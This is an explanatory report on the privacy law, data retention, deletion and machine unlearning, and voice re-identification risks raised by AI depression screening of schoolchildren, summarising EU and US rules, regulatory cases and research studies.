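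State laws protect this data unevenly. In 2023, New York banned schools from buying or using facial recognition, but it defines facial recognition as tools that identify people or verify who they are, so a program that looked only for depression in a pupil's face would probably be allowed. Washington's My Health My Data Act of 2023 is more relevant because it covers health information that a company infers from other data. But it exempts government agencies and education records under FERPA, so it would help an app user more than a public school pupil.

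The table shows how each law would treat the file on P0417.

| Law | Facial landmarks | Depression score | Main ways to fall outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Personal data; extra protection as biometric data only if used to identify her | Covered as health data | The holder cannot identify her |
| COPPA | Uncertain; covered as an identifier if software can recognise her from them | Covered if combined with identifying information | She turns 13, or a nonprofit runs the service |
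| HIPAA | Covered at a clinic; unclear whether Safe Harbor requires their removal | Covered at a clinic, but can stay in de-identified data | No health care provider or insurer is involved |
| Illinois biometric law | Uncertain; must be capable of identifying her | Outside | A public school or health care provider collects them |
| FERPA | Covered if the school or its agent keeps them | Covered on the same condition | Researchers collect the data for themselves |

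### When the coded file goes to someone else

If a university sends the file to an AI company and keeps the key, the university still holds personal data. It was unclear whether the company did too until 2025, when the EU's highest court addressed the question in a dispute about a failed bank.

After the Spanish bank Banco Popular failed in 2017, the EU's Single Resolution Board (SRB) invited former shareholders and creditors to comment on whether they should receive compensation. It replaced the names on some of the comments with codes and sent them to the consultancy Deloitte. Several people complained that the SRB had not told them it would share their comments. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees EU bodies, agreed with them, and the SRB challenged its decision in court.

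In its *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025), known as *EDPS v SRB*, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on three points that matter for screening data. A regulator need not analyse the content or effects of opinions to show that they relate to their author, because opinions are closely linked to the person who expresses them. Pseudonymised data are not always personal data for everyone, because the coding may prevent a recipient from identifying anyone. An organisation must judge its duty to inform people from its own point of view, at the time it collects the data.

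The case note *Case C-413/23 P, EDPS v. SRB* calls this a "relative" approach to personal data. The judgment interpreted a separate regulation for EU bodies, but the GDPR defines personal data and pseudonymisation in the same way, as Baker Botts' *CJEU Clarifies Requirements and Definition of Pseudonymisation* points out.

The university must tell P0417's family that it plans to send data to a company, even if the company could never identify the girl. The company's own duties depend on what it receives. If it could match the landmarks to online photographs by means it is reasonably likely to use, it holds personal data, and the score makes them health data. If the university sent only a score and an average pulse, with no age or class, the data might not be personal data for the company.

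In that case the company would have no GDPR duties towards the girl, and her parents could not make it delete her row. This is reasonable if she is unidentifiable, since the company could not find her row anyway. But the company has an incentive to conclude that it can't identify anyone, and a later recipient may know more than it does. A university can reduce this risk with a contract that bans attempts at re-identification and controls onward sharing.

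### The EU ban on inferring emotions in education

Since 2 February 2025, Article 5(1)(f) of the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and education institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. A company that breaks the ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Act applies to anyone who puts an AI system on the EU market, wherever they are based, according to the amended text reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

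The European Commission interpreted the ban in its February 2025 guidelines as covering only systems that base their inferences on biometric data. The AI Act defines such data more broadly than the GDPR does. It does not require that the data allow unique identification, so the landmarks in P0417 would count even if no software could recognise her from them. Voices, eye movements and heartbeats can also count.

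The ban does not cover a program that judges a pupil's mood only from text, such as a transcript or questionnaire answers. A school could therefore still use one, provided it did not add camera or voice analysis.

The ban on emotion recognition might not cover depression screening if depression is not an emotion. Psychiatrists diagnose depression partly from sleep, appetite and energy over at least two weeks, and a depressed pupil may smile throughout a session. A model trained on diagnoses does not have to label emotions. The Commission's guidelines state that identifying whether a person is sick is not emotion recognition.

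However, the Act excludes only physical states such as pain and fatigue, and low mood is a central symptom of depression. The Commission wants "emotion" interpreted broadly, and the guidelines give detecting depression as an example of a medical use of emotion recognition. Some screening systems clearly infer emotions as an intermediate step. For instance, Li and colleagues fed estimates of emotional tone into their model.

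If the ban applies, the school would need the medical or safety exception. However, the guidelines state that this exception does not cover systems for detecting burnout or depression in workers or pupils.

A developer could still argue that this sentence goes too far. It appears in a passage about monitoring general well-being, not looking for an illness so that a doctor can treat it. The Act itself exempts systems intended for medical reasons, and the requirement that therapeutic systems be medical devices with a CE mark (the manufacturer's declaration that a product meets EU rules) comes from the guidelines. The guidelines are non-binding, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025), and only the Court of Justice can interpret the ban authoritatively.

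The safety exception covers threats to life and health, so a developer could also invoke suicide prevention. That argument is fairly good for a pupil who has already told a counsellor about suicidal thoughts, but weak for a whole year group, because the guidelines limit either exception to what is strictly necessary, including how many people it covers and for how long. The school would have to check for less intrusive methods, such as a questionnaire. It also could not use the data for any other purpose, such as adding the recordings to a training set.

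EU schools should therefore assume that they cannot legally screen whole classes for depression by face or voice. A court might allow a clinician to use a certified device with one pupil, but a school that relied on this would be taking a legal risk for an uncertain benefit.

The ban depends on the setting. A hospital can use the same software on the same girl, and she can use it in an app at home. The Commission's example of a language-learning app that infers emotions suggests that the ban would apply if her school required the app.

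University research may also escape the ban, because the Act exempts AI systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research. Under this exemption, a team could plausibly record pupils and train a model afterwards. Once a school acts on the model's flags, it is much harder to argue that research is the sole purpose. A developer also cannot avoid the ban by calling a school rollout a trial, because the Act's rules on real-world testing, as amended by the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), leave Article 5 in force.

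### What changed in 2026

That amending regulation, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed many of the Act's duties but did not relax the ban on inferring emotions. In late 2026 the European Commission's *AI Act* page still listed emotion recognition in education among nine prohibited practices. The regulation also prohibited AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or non-consensual intimate images.

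The delay affects systems that the Act classes as high-risk, which are legal but come with duties such as managing risks, using suitable training data and ensuring human oversight. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a system can be high-risk because Annex III of the Act lists its use, or because it is (or is a safety component of) a regulated product that needs an outside assessment. Depression screening could qualify both ways, since Annex III includes emotion recognition and many diagnostic programs are medical devices.

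Annex III also includes systems that use biometric data to infer a sensitive characteristic and sort people by it. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) confirm that health is such a characteristic, giving the example of a system that infers early signs of disease from how patients walk. A system that sorted pupils by signs of depression in their faces would be similar.

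The ban applies to the school if depression is an emotion, which is disputed. If depression is only a health condition, the school can use the system, subject to the high-risk duties and data protection law.

Those duties do not yet apply. They start on 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026. The high-risk duties for Annex III had been due in August 2026, but the technical standards developers were meant to follow were late. For medical devices, the AI Act's duties will add to the existing device rules (Eglovitch, 2026, *EU Commission drafts guidelines on classifying high-risk systems under the AI Act*). The Commission planned to adopt its final guidelines on high-risk systems by the end of 2026.

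One duty that did start on time, on 2 August 2026, generally requires anyone who uses a permitted emotion recognition or biometric categorisation system to tell the people exposed to it. A clinic in the EU can therefore no longer lawfully film an adolescent for a game and infer her mood without telling her.

The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* points out that a system the AI Act permits can still be illegal for other reasons. Until the Act's duties for high-risk systems begin, many of the restrictions on screening outside schools will come from the GDPR.

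### Necessity, proportionality and impact assessments

Under the GDPR, an organisation can collect only the personal data it needs for its stated purpose. As in the Skellefteå attendance case, a school would have to explain why a less intrusive method would not achieve that purpose. The collection must also be proportionate, so even if only a recording would work, the benefit must be large enough to justify the intrusion.

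If a trial showed that adding face and voice recordings to a questionnaire found ten more depressed pupils per 1,000, a school could argue that the recordings were necessary to find those ten. It would still have to justify recording the other 990, and its case might depend on how ill the ten were and whether a counsellor could see them.

The same reasoning applies to each part of the file. A team may need landmarks to study facial movement but not the girl's class number, and her age in years but not her date of birth. If a model works just as well with ten landmarks as with 400, the team should keep only ten.

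Article 35 of the GDPR requires a data protection impact assessment before any processing that is likely to put people at high risk. European regulators have published nine criteria for identifying such processing, and in most cases meeting two is enough to require an assessment. A school screening project would usually meet at least four, because it scores people, uses health data, involves children and relies on new technology.

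The assessment must describe the processing, examine whether it is necessary and proportionate, and set out the risks and how they will be reduced. For P0417, it would cover the chance that a classmate recognises her, the effect of a false alarm, and what happens if someone steals the key. If the risk remains high despite the planned measures, the organisation must consult the regulator before it starts processing. If Chelmer Valley High School had done its assessment in time, it might have found the problems with its opt-out letter.

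From December 2027, public bodies must also assess how most Annex III high-risk systems they use affect fundamental rights, such as privacy and non-discrimination. *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing* (Rijo, 2026) reports on a Commission method for such assessments, written for EU-funded AI researchers. The method rates the likelihood and severity of harm to each right on a four-level scale, without numerical scores or averaging across rights.

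The rule against averaging severity scores is sensible because an average can hide a severe harm. If a school gave a project a severity of 1 for three rights and 4, the maximum, for privacy, the average would be only 1.75. To limit paperwork, the 2026 amendments let an organisation reuse relevant parts of its data protection assessment.

US federal law has no general requirement that schools or companies do a comparable assessment. An ethics committee weighs the risks of a research study, but a school that buys a finished screening product may need only its district's approval. Some states require companies to assess their use of sensitive data, but these laws usually exempt public bodies. Where no assessment is required, a parent could still ask the school to do one and publish it before the first session.

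## How long data is kept and how it is deleted

Within months of a screening session, several organisations may hold data made from a child's video, and most of that data remains when someone deletes the video. A parent who asks a school to delete the recording probably pictures only one video file.

### Six copies of one session

Suppose a university team brings a screening robot to a school, and a 12-year-old girl talks to it for ten minutes. The robot uploads the video to the university's server, where software computes her facial landmarks and a voice embedding. An outside company transcribes her speech. A model gives her a depression score, which the team sends to the school counsellor. Overnight, the server makes a backup. At the end of the year, the team trains a new model on all the pupils' data.

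| Copy | Who usually holds it | Why they keep it | What deletion requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video and audio | The university team | To correct errors or rerun the analysis with better software | Erasing the files on the server, the robot and any laptop |
| Landmarks and embedding | The team and anyone it shares them with | To train and compare models | Erasing her rows, and getting every recipient to do the same |
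| Transcript | The team and the speech company | To analyse her words; the company may also want to improve its product | A request to the company, backed by a contract |
| Depression score | The team, the school and perhaps a clinic | To arrange and record care | Finding it in notes, emails and spreadsheets, unless the law requires the holder to keep it |
| Backup | The IT department or a cloud company | To recover from a crash or an attack | Waiting for the backup to expire, or destroying an encryption key |
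| Trained model | The team, and later perhaps a company | To screen other pupils | Retraining it without her data, or destroying it |

Families may not know that a speech company is involved. Some of these companies delete the audio as soon as they return the text, while others keep it for a while or use it to improve their software. The girl's parents have no account with the company, so they depend on whatever terms the university negotiated. Software inside the robot's app can also send data elsewhere. In 2025 the FTC settled a case against Apitor, a Chinese company that makes robot toys for children aged 6 to 14. The FTC had alleged that an outside firm's code in the toys' app let that firm collect children's locations.

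An IT department usually can't remove one pupil from a backup without rewriting the whole backup, so it lets old backups expire after some weeks or months. If the server crashes before then, restoring it from a backup brings the pupil's deleted files back. The team therefore needs a list of the codes whose files were deleted, so that it can delete those files again after any restore. It could also encrypt each pupil's files with a separate key. Destroying that key makes every encrypted copy unreadable, including those in backups, but does not affect a copy that someone has already decrypted and saved elsewhere.

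The team also has to know which files are hers. If it has destroyed the list that links codes to names, it may have no way to find them. Under Article 11 of the GDPR, an organisation that cannot identify a person's data does not have to comply with her deletion request unless she supplies information that identifies it. For a face video, she might have to send the team a new picture of her face.

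### Legal time limits

Under Article 5 of the GDPR, an organisation can keep data in a form that identifies people only for as long as the purpose for processing it requires. The GDPR does not set a number of years. A school that screens pupils to decide who should see a counsellor has little reason to keep the videos once the counsellor has the results.

Researchers can keep personal data longer if they use it solely for research and protect it with safeguards such as pseudonymisation. This exception has no fixed end date, so a team that keeps planning new papers could try to justify storing a face video for decades. A company could not use the exception to store the same video for a commercial screening service.

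Article 17 of the GDPR gives people a right to have their data erased in several situations, including when an online service offered directly to a child collected the data on the basis of consent. Under the regulation's introductory text, the person can still use this right as an adult. A 25-year-old can therefore ask an app company to delete the voice recordings it made when she was 12, even if her mother agreed to them. The company normally has one month to respond.

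A university that records pupils in a classroom is not offering them an online service, so a pupil who wants her data erased would need another ground, such as withdrawing the consent on which the university relied. The university can refuse if erasure would make the research impossible or seriously impair it. It would struggle to argue this if one pupil out of 3,783 asked, but would find it easier if a third of the participants asked at once.

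US research rules include no comparable right to deletion. HHS guidance lets researchers keep analysing data they collected before a participant withdrew, and the FDA expects teams running clinical trials to keep such data in the study database. A US family that wants data deleted after withdrawing can check whether the consent form promises it.

Under stricter COPPA wording that has applied since 22 April 2026, a child's personal information "may not be retained indefinitely". Companies must delete it once they no longer reasonably need it for the specific purpose they collected it for. They must also publish a written retention policy that gives the purpose of collection, the business need for keeping the data and a timeframe for deleting it.

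A policy of keeping recordings "for as long as we need them to improve our services" would fail the requirement to give a timeframe. "We delete audio 30 days after the session" would meet it. But the company chooses the period, and a parent may find it hard to judge whether two years is reasonable. According to the legal blog Data Protection Report (2025), regulators are unlikely to audit companies' deletion, but after security incidents they have begun to fine companies for having kept too much data. Those fines come too late to protect children whose data was exposed in the incident.

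Illinois's biometric privacy law requires a private company to destroy a faceprint or voiceprint once the original purpose for collecting it has been achieved, or within three years of the person's last interaction with the company, whichever comes first.

### Consent for AI training

A developer could justify never deleting recordings by saying that more of them would improve its model. The FTC wrote in its commentary on the 2025 COPPA amendments that disclosing a child's data to third parties "to train or otherwise develop artificial intelligence technologies" is not integral to a service. A screening company therefore needs a second parental consent under COPPA before it gives a 12-year-old's voice recording to a speech-recognition developer for training.

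The statement is about disclosure, so it does not directly cover a company that trains its own model. That company still can't keep a recording indefinitely by calling it training material.

Data Protection Report notes that the FTC did not explain whether the consent requirement covers training on data that a company collected before the amendments took effect, how the duty to delete applies to training data, or what a company must do if a parent withdraws consent after training. Screening developers are most likely to face the last of these situations.

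### Amazon's Alexa and the Kurbo app

Two earlier settlements suggest what the FTC might demand. In 2023 it took action over Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, which saved each spoken request as an audio file and a transcript. More than 800,000 children had their own Alexa profiles, which held their name, birth date and gender. Amazon linked the recordings to those profiles.

The complaint described by the FTC alleges that Amazon kept children's recordings indefinitely unless a parent asked it to delete them, and that even then it failed to remove the transcripts from all its databases. Amazon said it kept the recordings to respond to commands, improve speech recognition and let parents review what was recorded. The FTC objected that because children speak differently from adults, the recordings gave Amazon a valuable training set, to the children's detriment. In its advice to other companies,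 the FTC said that 30,000 Amazon employees had access to users' recordings for at least a year, and that many of them had no business need for it.

Amazon agreed to pay $25 million, or about $31 per child profile. According to the Justice Department's *Amazon Agrees to Injunctive Relief and $25 Million Civil Penalty*, Amazon also has to delete children's profiles unused for 18 months, unless a parent asks to keep them. Once a parent has asked for deletion, Amazon can't use the data to create or improve a product. The terms the two agencies announced did not require Amazon to destroy speech models it had already trained.

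The FTC had been tougher on models in 2022, in a case against WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, and its subsidiary Kurbo. Their weight-loss app recorded the food, activity and weight of children as young as eight. Children could get past the age check by claiming to be over 13, and hundreds of them later changed their birth dates to show they were younger. The complaint alleged that the companies kept using these children's data without proper parental consent and deleted it only when a parent asked.

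The companies paid $1.5 million and had to delete the children's data unless they obtained a parent's consent to keep it. They also had to destroy any "models or algorithms" they had developed even partly with data they had collected illegally from children. This was the first COPPA case with such a remedy, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *FTC Requires Algorithmic Disgorgement as a COPPA Remedy for First Time*. The order allowed the companies to keep data collected later for no more than one year after the child last used the app. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *FTC COPPA Settlement Requires Deletion of Children's Personal Information* (2022) adds that the companies had to confirm in writing that they had destroyed the data from accounts without consent.

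The Kurbo case is the closer precedent for AI screening because Kurbo collected health-related data from children. A screening company that trained a model on 12-year-olds' faces without valid consent could have to delete the model as well as the videos.

In a more recent case, *Farwell v. Google*, families in Illinois alleged that Google's education software had created face and voice models of pupils without the consent that state law requires. Google agreed to pay $8.75 million, and a judge gave final approval on 17 October 2025, according to *Google Education Privacy Settlement Approved* (2025) by Bursor & Fisher, a law firm for the families. The settlement covers pupils who had a face or voice model, or had the matching feature switched on, between March 2015 and May 2025 (*$8.75M Google Settlement Resolves Class Action Lawsuit Over Alleged Chromebook Privacy Violations*). Legal Newsline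 expected each pupil to receive $30 to $100 and reported that the lawyers could ask for up to $3.5 million. The $8.75 million is a small sum for a large company to pay over a decade of pupils' data, and the settlement does not establish whether Google broke the law.

### Removing a pupil from a trained model

Deleting a pupil's record does not change a model that has already learned from it. A very simple model shows why. Suppose a program stores the average voice pitch of 100 pupils, 220 hertz, and compares new pupils with it. One girl's pitch was 270 hertz. If the team deletes her row from the data, the program still uses 220. To remove her influence, the team has to compute the average again from the other 99 pupils:

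(100 × 220 − 270) / 99 ≈ 219.5

A neural network is much harder to correct because it learns in many small steps. At each step, the software adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to reduce the error on a few records:

new weights = old weights − η × (gradient of the error on those records)

The gradient gives the direction in which the error grows fastest, and η sets the size of the step. Once the girl's record has shifted the weights, every later step starts from a slightly different point, which also changes the adjustments for other pupils. Nobody can find her contribution at the end and subtract it. Her contribution is usually tiny, but networks can memorise unusual records, and an outsider can sometimes test whether a particular person was in the training data.

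Retraining a model from scratch without a pupil's record completely removes that record's influence on the model. For a large language model, this could cost many millions of dollars. A screening model trained on a few thousand pupils might take only hours to retrain, so its developer can't easily refuse because of the cost. However, retraining requires everyone else's data, so a team that deleted all its recordings promptly after training can no longer do it. Respecting the storage limit can therefore make it harder to honour a later withdrawal of consent.

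Bourtoule and colleagues proposed a cheaper form of retraining in *Machine Unlearning* (2021). The developer divides the participants into groups, trains a separate model on each group and combines the models' predictions. If a team divided 3,783 pupils into 20 groups, it would have to retrain only one model, on about 189 pupils, when one pupil withdrew. But if 50 pupils withdrew at random, the expected number of models to retrain would be

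20 × (1 − (19/20)⁵⁰) ≈ 18.5

and the saving would almost disappear. Each model also learns from fewer pupils, which can make it less accurate.

Other methods, usually called approximate unlearning, adjust the finished model instead. For example, a developer can train it to do worse on the deleted record while keeping its performance on the rest. This is quick, but it is hard to tell whether the record's influence is gone. The best check is to compare the result with a model retrained without the record, but a developer who had that model would not need unlearning.

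Tests on language models suggest that compressing a model can restore material that was meant to be removed. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024), Zhang and colleagues examined unlearning methods designed to keep a model useful. The models retained about 21% of the material they were supposed to forget, and 83% after the researchers stored the weights with fewer digits, a routine way to make a model run on cheaper hardware. A screening model is far smaller and may behave differently, but its developer might well compress it the same way to run it on a school tablet.

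Unlearning can expose the person who asked for it. Anyone who sees the average pitch before and after the girl's withdrawal can estimate her pitch as 100 × 220 − 99 × 219.5 = 269.5, close to the real 270. Bertran and colleagues showed in 2024 that a similar comparison could recover a deleted record almost perfectly from a linear regression, a simple statistical model. A developer can reduce this risk by removing many people at once instead of publishing a new version after each request.

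Destroying the model avoids these technical problems, provided the developer finds every installed copy and every later model built from it. It also wastes the data of families who were happy to take part, and any school using the model loses it. Destruction is reasonable if the developer had no right to most of the data. For a single withdrawal from a properly run study, it would make more sense to leave the pupil's data out of the next scheduled retraining and tell families in advance when that will be.

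In a December 2024 opinion, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, confirmed that they may order a developer to erase an unlawful dataset or the model trained on it.

### Old records in a breach or a sale

Schools' stored pupil records can be exposed in a breach, as happened at PowerSchool, a US company whose software holds grades, contact details, medical alerts and other school records. The attacker used login details stolen from a support contractor, which worked without a second check such as a code sent to a phone. PowerSchool began notifying school districts in January 2025. The breach exposed data on more than 60 million students and 10 million teachers, according to K-12 Dive.

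PowerSchool paid a ransom to have the stolen data erased, but SecurityWeek reports that the attackers kept it and began extorting school districts. A court sentenced Matthew Lane, a 19-year-old student, to four years in prison and ordered him to pay about $14 million in restitution, but these penalties could not restore the schools' control over the data.

Many of the people affected by the PowerSchool breach had left school long before. Global News' *PowerSchool breach shows need for bringing school boards in line* reports that one Ontario school board held data going back to 1965 and another to 1985. Ontario's privacy commissioner, Patricia Kosseim, found that some institutions had collected sensitive data they did not need and kept it far too long, without proper retention schedules or regular deletion (CP24 (2025)).

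In Newfoundland and Labrador, the student records stolen in the PowerSchool breach went back to 1995 and included 244,917 health-card numbers. The province's Office of the Information and Privacy Commissioner concluded in *Office of the Information and Privacy Commissioner releases Report P-2026-001* (2026) that the education department had no authority to collect or keep those numbers. The attackers could not have taken them if the department had not kept them, however poor PowerSchool's security was.

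A school that uses an outside screening company would face the same dependence on a supplier. *Ontario and Alberta privacy commissioners release investigation findings into PowerSchool breach* (Office of the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Alberta, 2025) lists weak contracts and a failure to check whether PowerSchool kept its promises among the findings. In October 2026, *Hackers Steal Personal Data of Millions of California Students in Massive Breach* (Blume, Khouri and Kaleem, 2026) reported another breach, in which thieves took data on current and former pupils from Educational Testing Service, which helps run California's school tests.

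The effect of retention is easy to estimate. If a school films 200 pupils a year and deletes each video after a year, a thief can take about 200 videos. If it keeps them for 20 years, the thief can take 4,000. The risk to each pupil also grows with time. If the chance of a breach is p each year, the chance of at least one in t years is

1 − (1 − p)ᵗ

With an illustrative p of 1%, that is 1% over one year and about 18% over 20.

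A province can cancel a stolen health-card number and issue a new one, but it cannot do this for a face. Some face-login systems store a scrambled template that the operator can replace after a leak, although replacing it does not help if a thief has the original video and can compute a new template. Voice recordings raise the same problem, and a clear one may also be enough for software to imitate the speaker. A 12-year-old's face and voice will change much more as she grows than a 17-year-old's.

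Data can also pass to a stranger legally. The chatbot company Character.ai put its business up for auction in bankruptcy in late 2026. According to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users’ Private Chats* (2026), the sale included the chats of more than 21 million US accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors. Some users had discussed self-harm or suicidal thoughts, and the company had given risk scores to users it flagged. A flagged user's file would look a lot like a transcript and score from AI screening.

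The attorneys general of many states objected that the proposed terms of Character.AI's bankruptcy sale would not require the buyer to honour deletion requests. Jones (2026), in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*, argued that the court should also pause the sale of the AI models, because the company may have built them with data it had no right to use. The company still announced a winning bidder for its platform and models on 2 December (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026)). A court hearing was due later that month, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). A family that trusts a screening company can't be sure it could trust a buyer of the company's assets, so a short retention period gives the child protection that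 the current owner's promise can't.

### Reasons to keep data longer

One drawback of early deletion is that it prevents long-term follow-up. Ozturk and colleagues could study whether facial movement predicts depression only because they could link each girl's recording to a diagnosis up to three years later. If a team deletes everything after a year, nobody will learn whether the pupils it flagged became ill.

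Other researchers also need the data to check published results. Models that had done well in small studies did much worse on the pupils Xu and colleagues filmed, and researchers may need the original files to find out why. The German Research Foundation, a major public funder, generally expects researchers to keep the data behind a publication for ten years.

A pupil may need the records later. If a model failed to flag a girl who later attempted suicide, her family might want an investigation, and investigators would need her score, the data used to produce it and the exact version of the model. In England, someone injured as a child can generally sue until they turn 21, and the National Health Service usually keeps children's health records until at least their 25th birthday. Access logs, which record who opened a file, also matter. *When student data is hacked & stolen* (2025), by a Canadian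 privacy lawyer, mentions that PowerSchool kept its logs only briefly, which made earlier suspicious activity harder to detect.

These are good reasons to keep some of the data, but few of them require the video. An investigator can examine a missed case with the derived features, the score and the model. A follow-up study needs the features and a way to contact the family. The best argument for keeping the video is that the software used to compute the features may turn out to be faulty, and researchers can't correct the features without the original video.

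A team could deal with that by keeping the videos of a random 10% of pupils, with their families' specific agreement, and deleting the rest after quality checks. For 3,783 pupils, that would leave about 378 videos to protect, probably enough to detect a serious fault in the software. The team should set a date for deleting those videos and make the holder of a named post at the university responsible for doing it, since the researchers who filmed the pupils may have left by then.

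## Identifying a young person by voice

Someone who obtains an unnamed recording of a pupil's voice can use speaker recognition software to search for the same voice elsewhere, for example in videos the pupil has posted online.

Speaker-recognition software computes an embedding of each recording and scores how similar two embeddings are. If the score is above a threshold, the software treats the two clips as the same speaker. It can wrongly match two different people (a false acceptance) or fail to match two clips of the same person (a false rejection). Raising the threshold reduces false acceptances but increases false rejections. The equal error rate (EER) is the error rate at the threshold where the two rates are equal. It is 0% for a perfect recogniser and 50% for one that guesses. When researchers test how well a recording is protected, a higher EER means better protection for the pupil.

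A low EER does not guarantee a successful search. Suppose a recogniser with an EER of 2% compares a girl's clip with 1,000 named voices, including hers. It will probably accept hers, but it will also accept about 20 others. An attacker can raise the threshold to get rid of most of the wrong names, at the risk of losing the right one. At any given threshold,

expected false matches = number of comparisons × false acceptance rate

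so a larger search produces more false matches.

### An attack on medical recordings

Wiepert, Malin and colleagues (2024), in *Reidentification of Participants in Shared Clinical Data Sets*, simulated an attempt to identify patients by voice. The attacker receives medical recordings without names, collects recordings of named speakers from the web and tries to name as many patients as possible. The attacker knows nothing else about the patients, not even their age or sex.

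The researchers had no dataset with both medical recordings and web videos of the same people, so they used two separate ones. One, VoxCeleb, contains about 1.28 million clips of 7,363 speakers, taken from celebrity interviews on YouTube. The other came from the Mayo Clinic, a US medical centre, and held 19,195 recordings of 941 people doing standard speech tasks. Nearly all of those recordings contained abnormal speech.

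The team drew two sets of speakers from VoxCeleb, a named set of 1,000 to 7,205 and an unnamed set of 150 to 1,000 with one recording per speaker. Only five people were in both sets, because an attacker's collection would probably include few of the patients. The ECAPA-TDNN network computed the embeddings, and a statistical classifier scored every pair. The team set a strict threshold by weighting a false acceptance 100 times as heavily as a false rejection, and repeated each test with 50 random draws of speakers.

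The attacker correctly named about two of the five people, however large the search was. But the number of false matches per true match rose from 0.02 at about 100,000 comparisons to roughly 1 at 3 million and 1.41 at 6 million. If there are r false matches for each true one, the chance that a reported match is right is

1 / (1 + r)

which falls from 98% in the smallest search to 41% in the largest.

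Knowing that exactly five people were in both sets barely helped the attacker. When the attacker kept only the five best matches, there were still 1.24 false matches per true one at 6 million comparisons. When everyone in the unnamed set was also in the named set, almost every match was correct, with 0.008 false matches per true one in the largest search. An attacker therefore gains most by collecting named recordings of the people in the unnamed set, which is easier if the attacker knows which school or class made the unnamed recordings.

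### Why the speech task matters

Wiepert and colleagues used the Mayo Clinic recordings to test whether some speech tasks identify people better than others. The named set had 500 patients repeating sentences, and the unnamed set had 55 patients, again with five in both. There were 0.54 false matches per true match when the unnamed patients also repeated a sentence, and 1.09 when they read a passage aloud. When they held a long "aaaah", there were 98.5, so nearly all of the matches were false.

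But when both sets contained held vowels, the figure dropped to 0.39. The researchers suggest that what the software learns about a speaker from sentences does not apply to a held vowel. The software can compare two held vowels well because they contain little besides the features of the voice itself, with no differences in wording or emphasis.

A pupil is easier to identify from a recorded chat with a screening robot, because the chat contains the same kind of connected speech as an online video. A held vowel would be harder to match, as long as nobody has a named collection of held vowels, but it would give a screening model no information about what the pupil thinks or feels.

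Wiepert and colleagues call the practical risk small. An attacker would have to search a very large number of voices, many patients' voices would not be among them, and most people who receive medical data have no reason to try. Contracts and monitored access discourage others. The researchers also think their main results overstate the risk somewhat, because ECAPA-TDNN was trained on most of the VoxCeleb recordings they used to test it.

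Their conclusion applies to a stranger with no other information. They point out that comparing only men with men would cut the number of comparisons by three-quarters, and that people who reveal they took part in a study effectively reduce the attacker's search to one person. In *CANDOR*, Muller, Roberts and colleagues (2026) applied the same method to three datasets that each contain a single person with impaired speech. In a search among about 2,300 speakers, only 2% to 14% of the matches were right for two of the datasets, but 82% were right for the third. When the search covered only that one person, nearly all the matches were right. A classmate who already suspects whose voice is on a file needs only this narrower search to confirm it.

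### What newer recognisers change

Recognisers have improved since Wiepert and colleagues ran their attack. In *ReDimNet2+*, Borodin, Kudryavtsev and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 63,934 speakers and tested it on four-second clips. Its EER on a standard VoxCeleb test was 0.35%, compared with 0.88% for a version of ECAPA-TDNN under the same conditions. When the team degraded the test clips in 26 ways, such as adding noise or compressing them like a phone call, the new model's EER was 1.99%, down from 7.21% for the model it started from. A short, compressed clip from social media may therefore be more useful to an attacker than it was a few years ago.

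The effect on the attack against medical recordings is harder to estimate, because a lower EER does not guarantee an equal gain at a very strict threshold. If a newer model found the same true matches with half as many false ones, a match would become as likely to be wrong as right at 6 million comparisons instead of 3 million. Wiepert and colleagues warned that better recognisers could substantially increase the risk.

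### Children's voices

The recognisers described so far learned mostly from adults. They often do worse on children, whose voices are higher and more variable.

In *Child-Centric Voice Anonymization*, Tushar, Miao and Tong (2026) tested an adult-trained recogniser on several sets of original recordings. Its equal error rate (EER) was 15.39% for one set of children aged 8 to 11 and 2.24% for another aged 11 to 15. Age explains only part of that gap, since the EER was 0.01% for a third set, aged 7 to 11. The sets probably also differ in background noise, microphones and clip length.

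Zheng, Shetty and colleagues (2025) give a cleaner comparison in *An Age-Agnostic System for Robust Speaker Verification*, with US pupils from kindergarten to grade 10 reading the same kind of scripted material. They tested a version of ECAPA-TDNN trained on adults, then retrained it on about 24 hours of speech from 866 children and tested it again on other children.

| Speakers (approximate age) | EER, trained on adults | EER, retrained on children |
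|---|---|---|
| Kindergarten (5–6) | 30.65% | 8.90% |
| Grade 5 (10–11) | 12.55% | 3.60% |
| Grade 8 (13–14) | 6.15% | 2.40% |
| Grade 10 (15–16) | 6.15% | 3.20% |
| Adults | 0.80% | 7.01% |

Retraining cut the error for 10-year-olds by more than two-thirds. A privacy test with an adult-trained recogniser therefore understates how easily someone could identify a child. For a determined attacker, 24 hours of children's speech is not much to find. Retraining made the recogniser worse on adults, but Zheng and colleagues also built a combined system that nearly matched the retrained one on children and had an EER of 1.89% on adults.

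Even much older software could identify a child by voice within a small group. *Speaker Recognition for Children's Speech* (2016) reports that a program identified the right child in a simulated class of 30 about 90% of the time for the youngest age group and 99% for the oldest.

### How growth weakens a match

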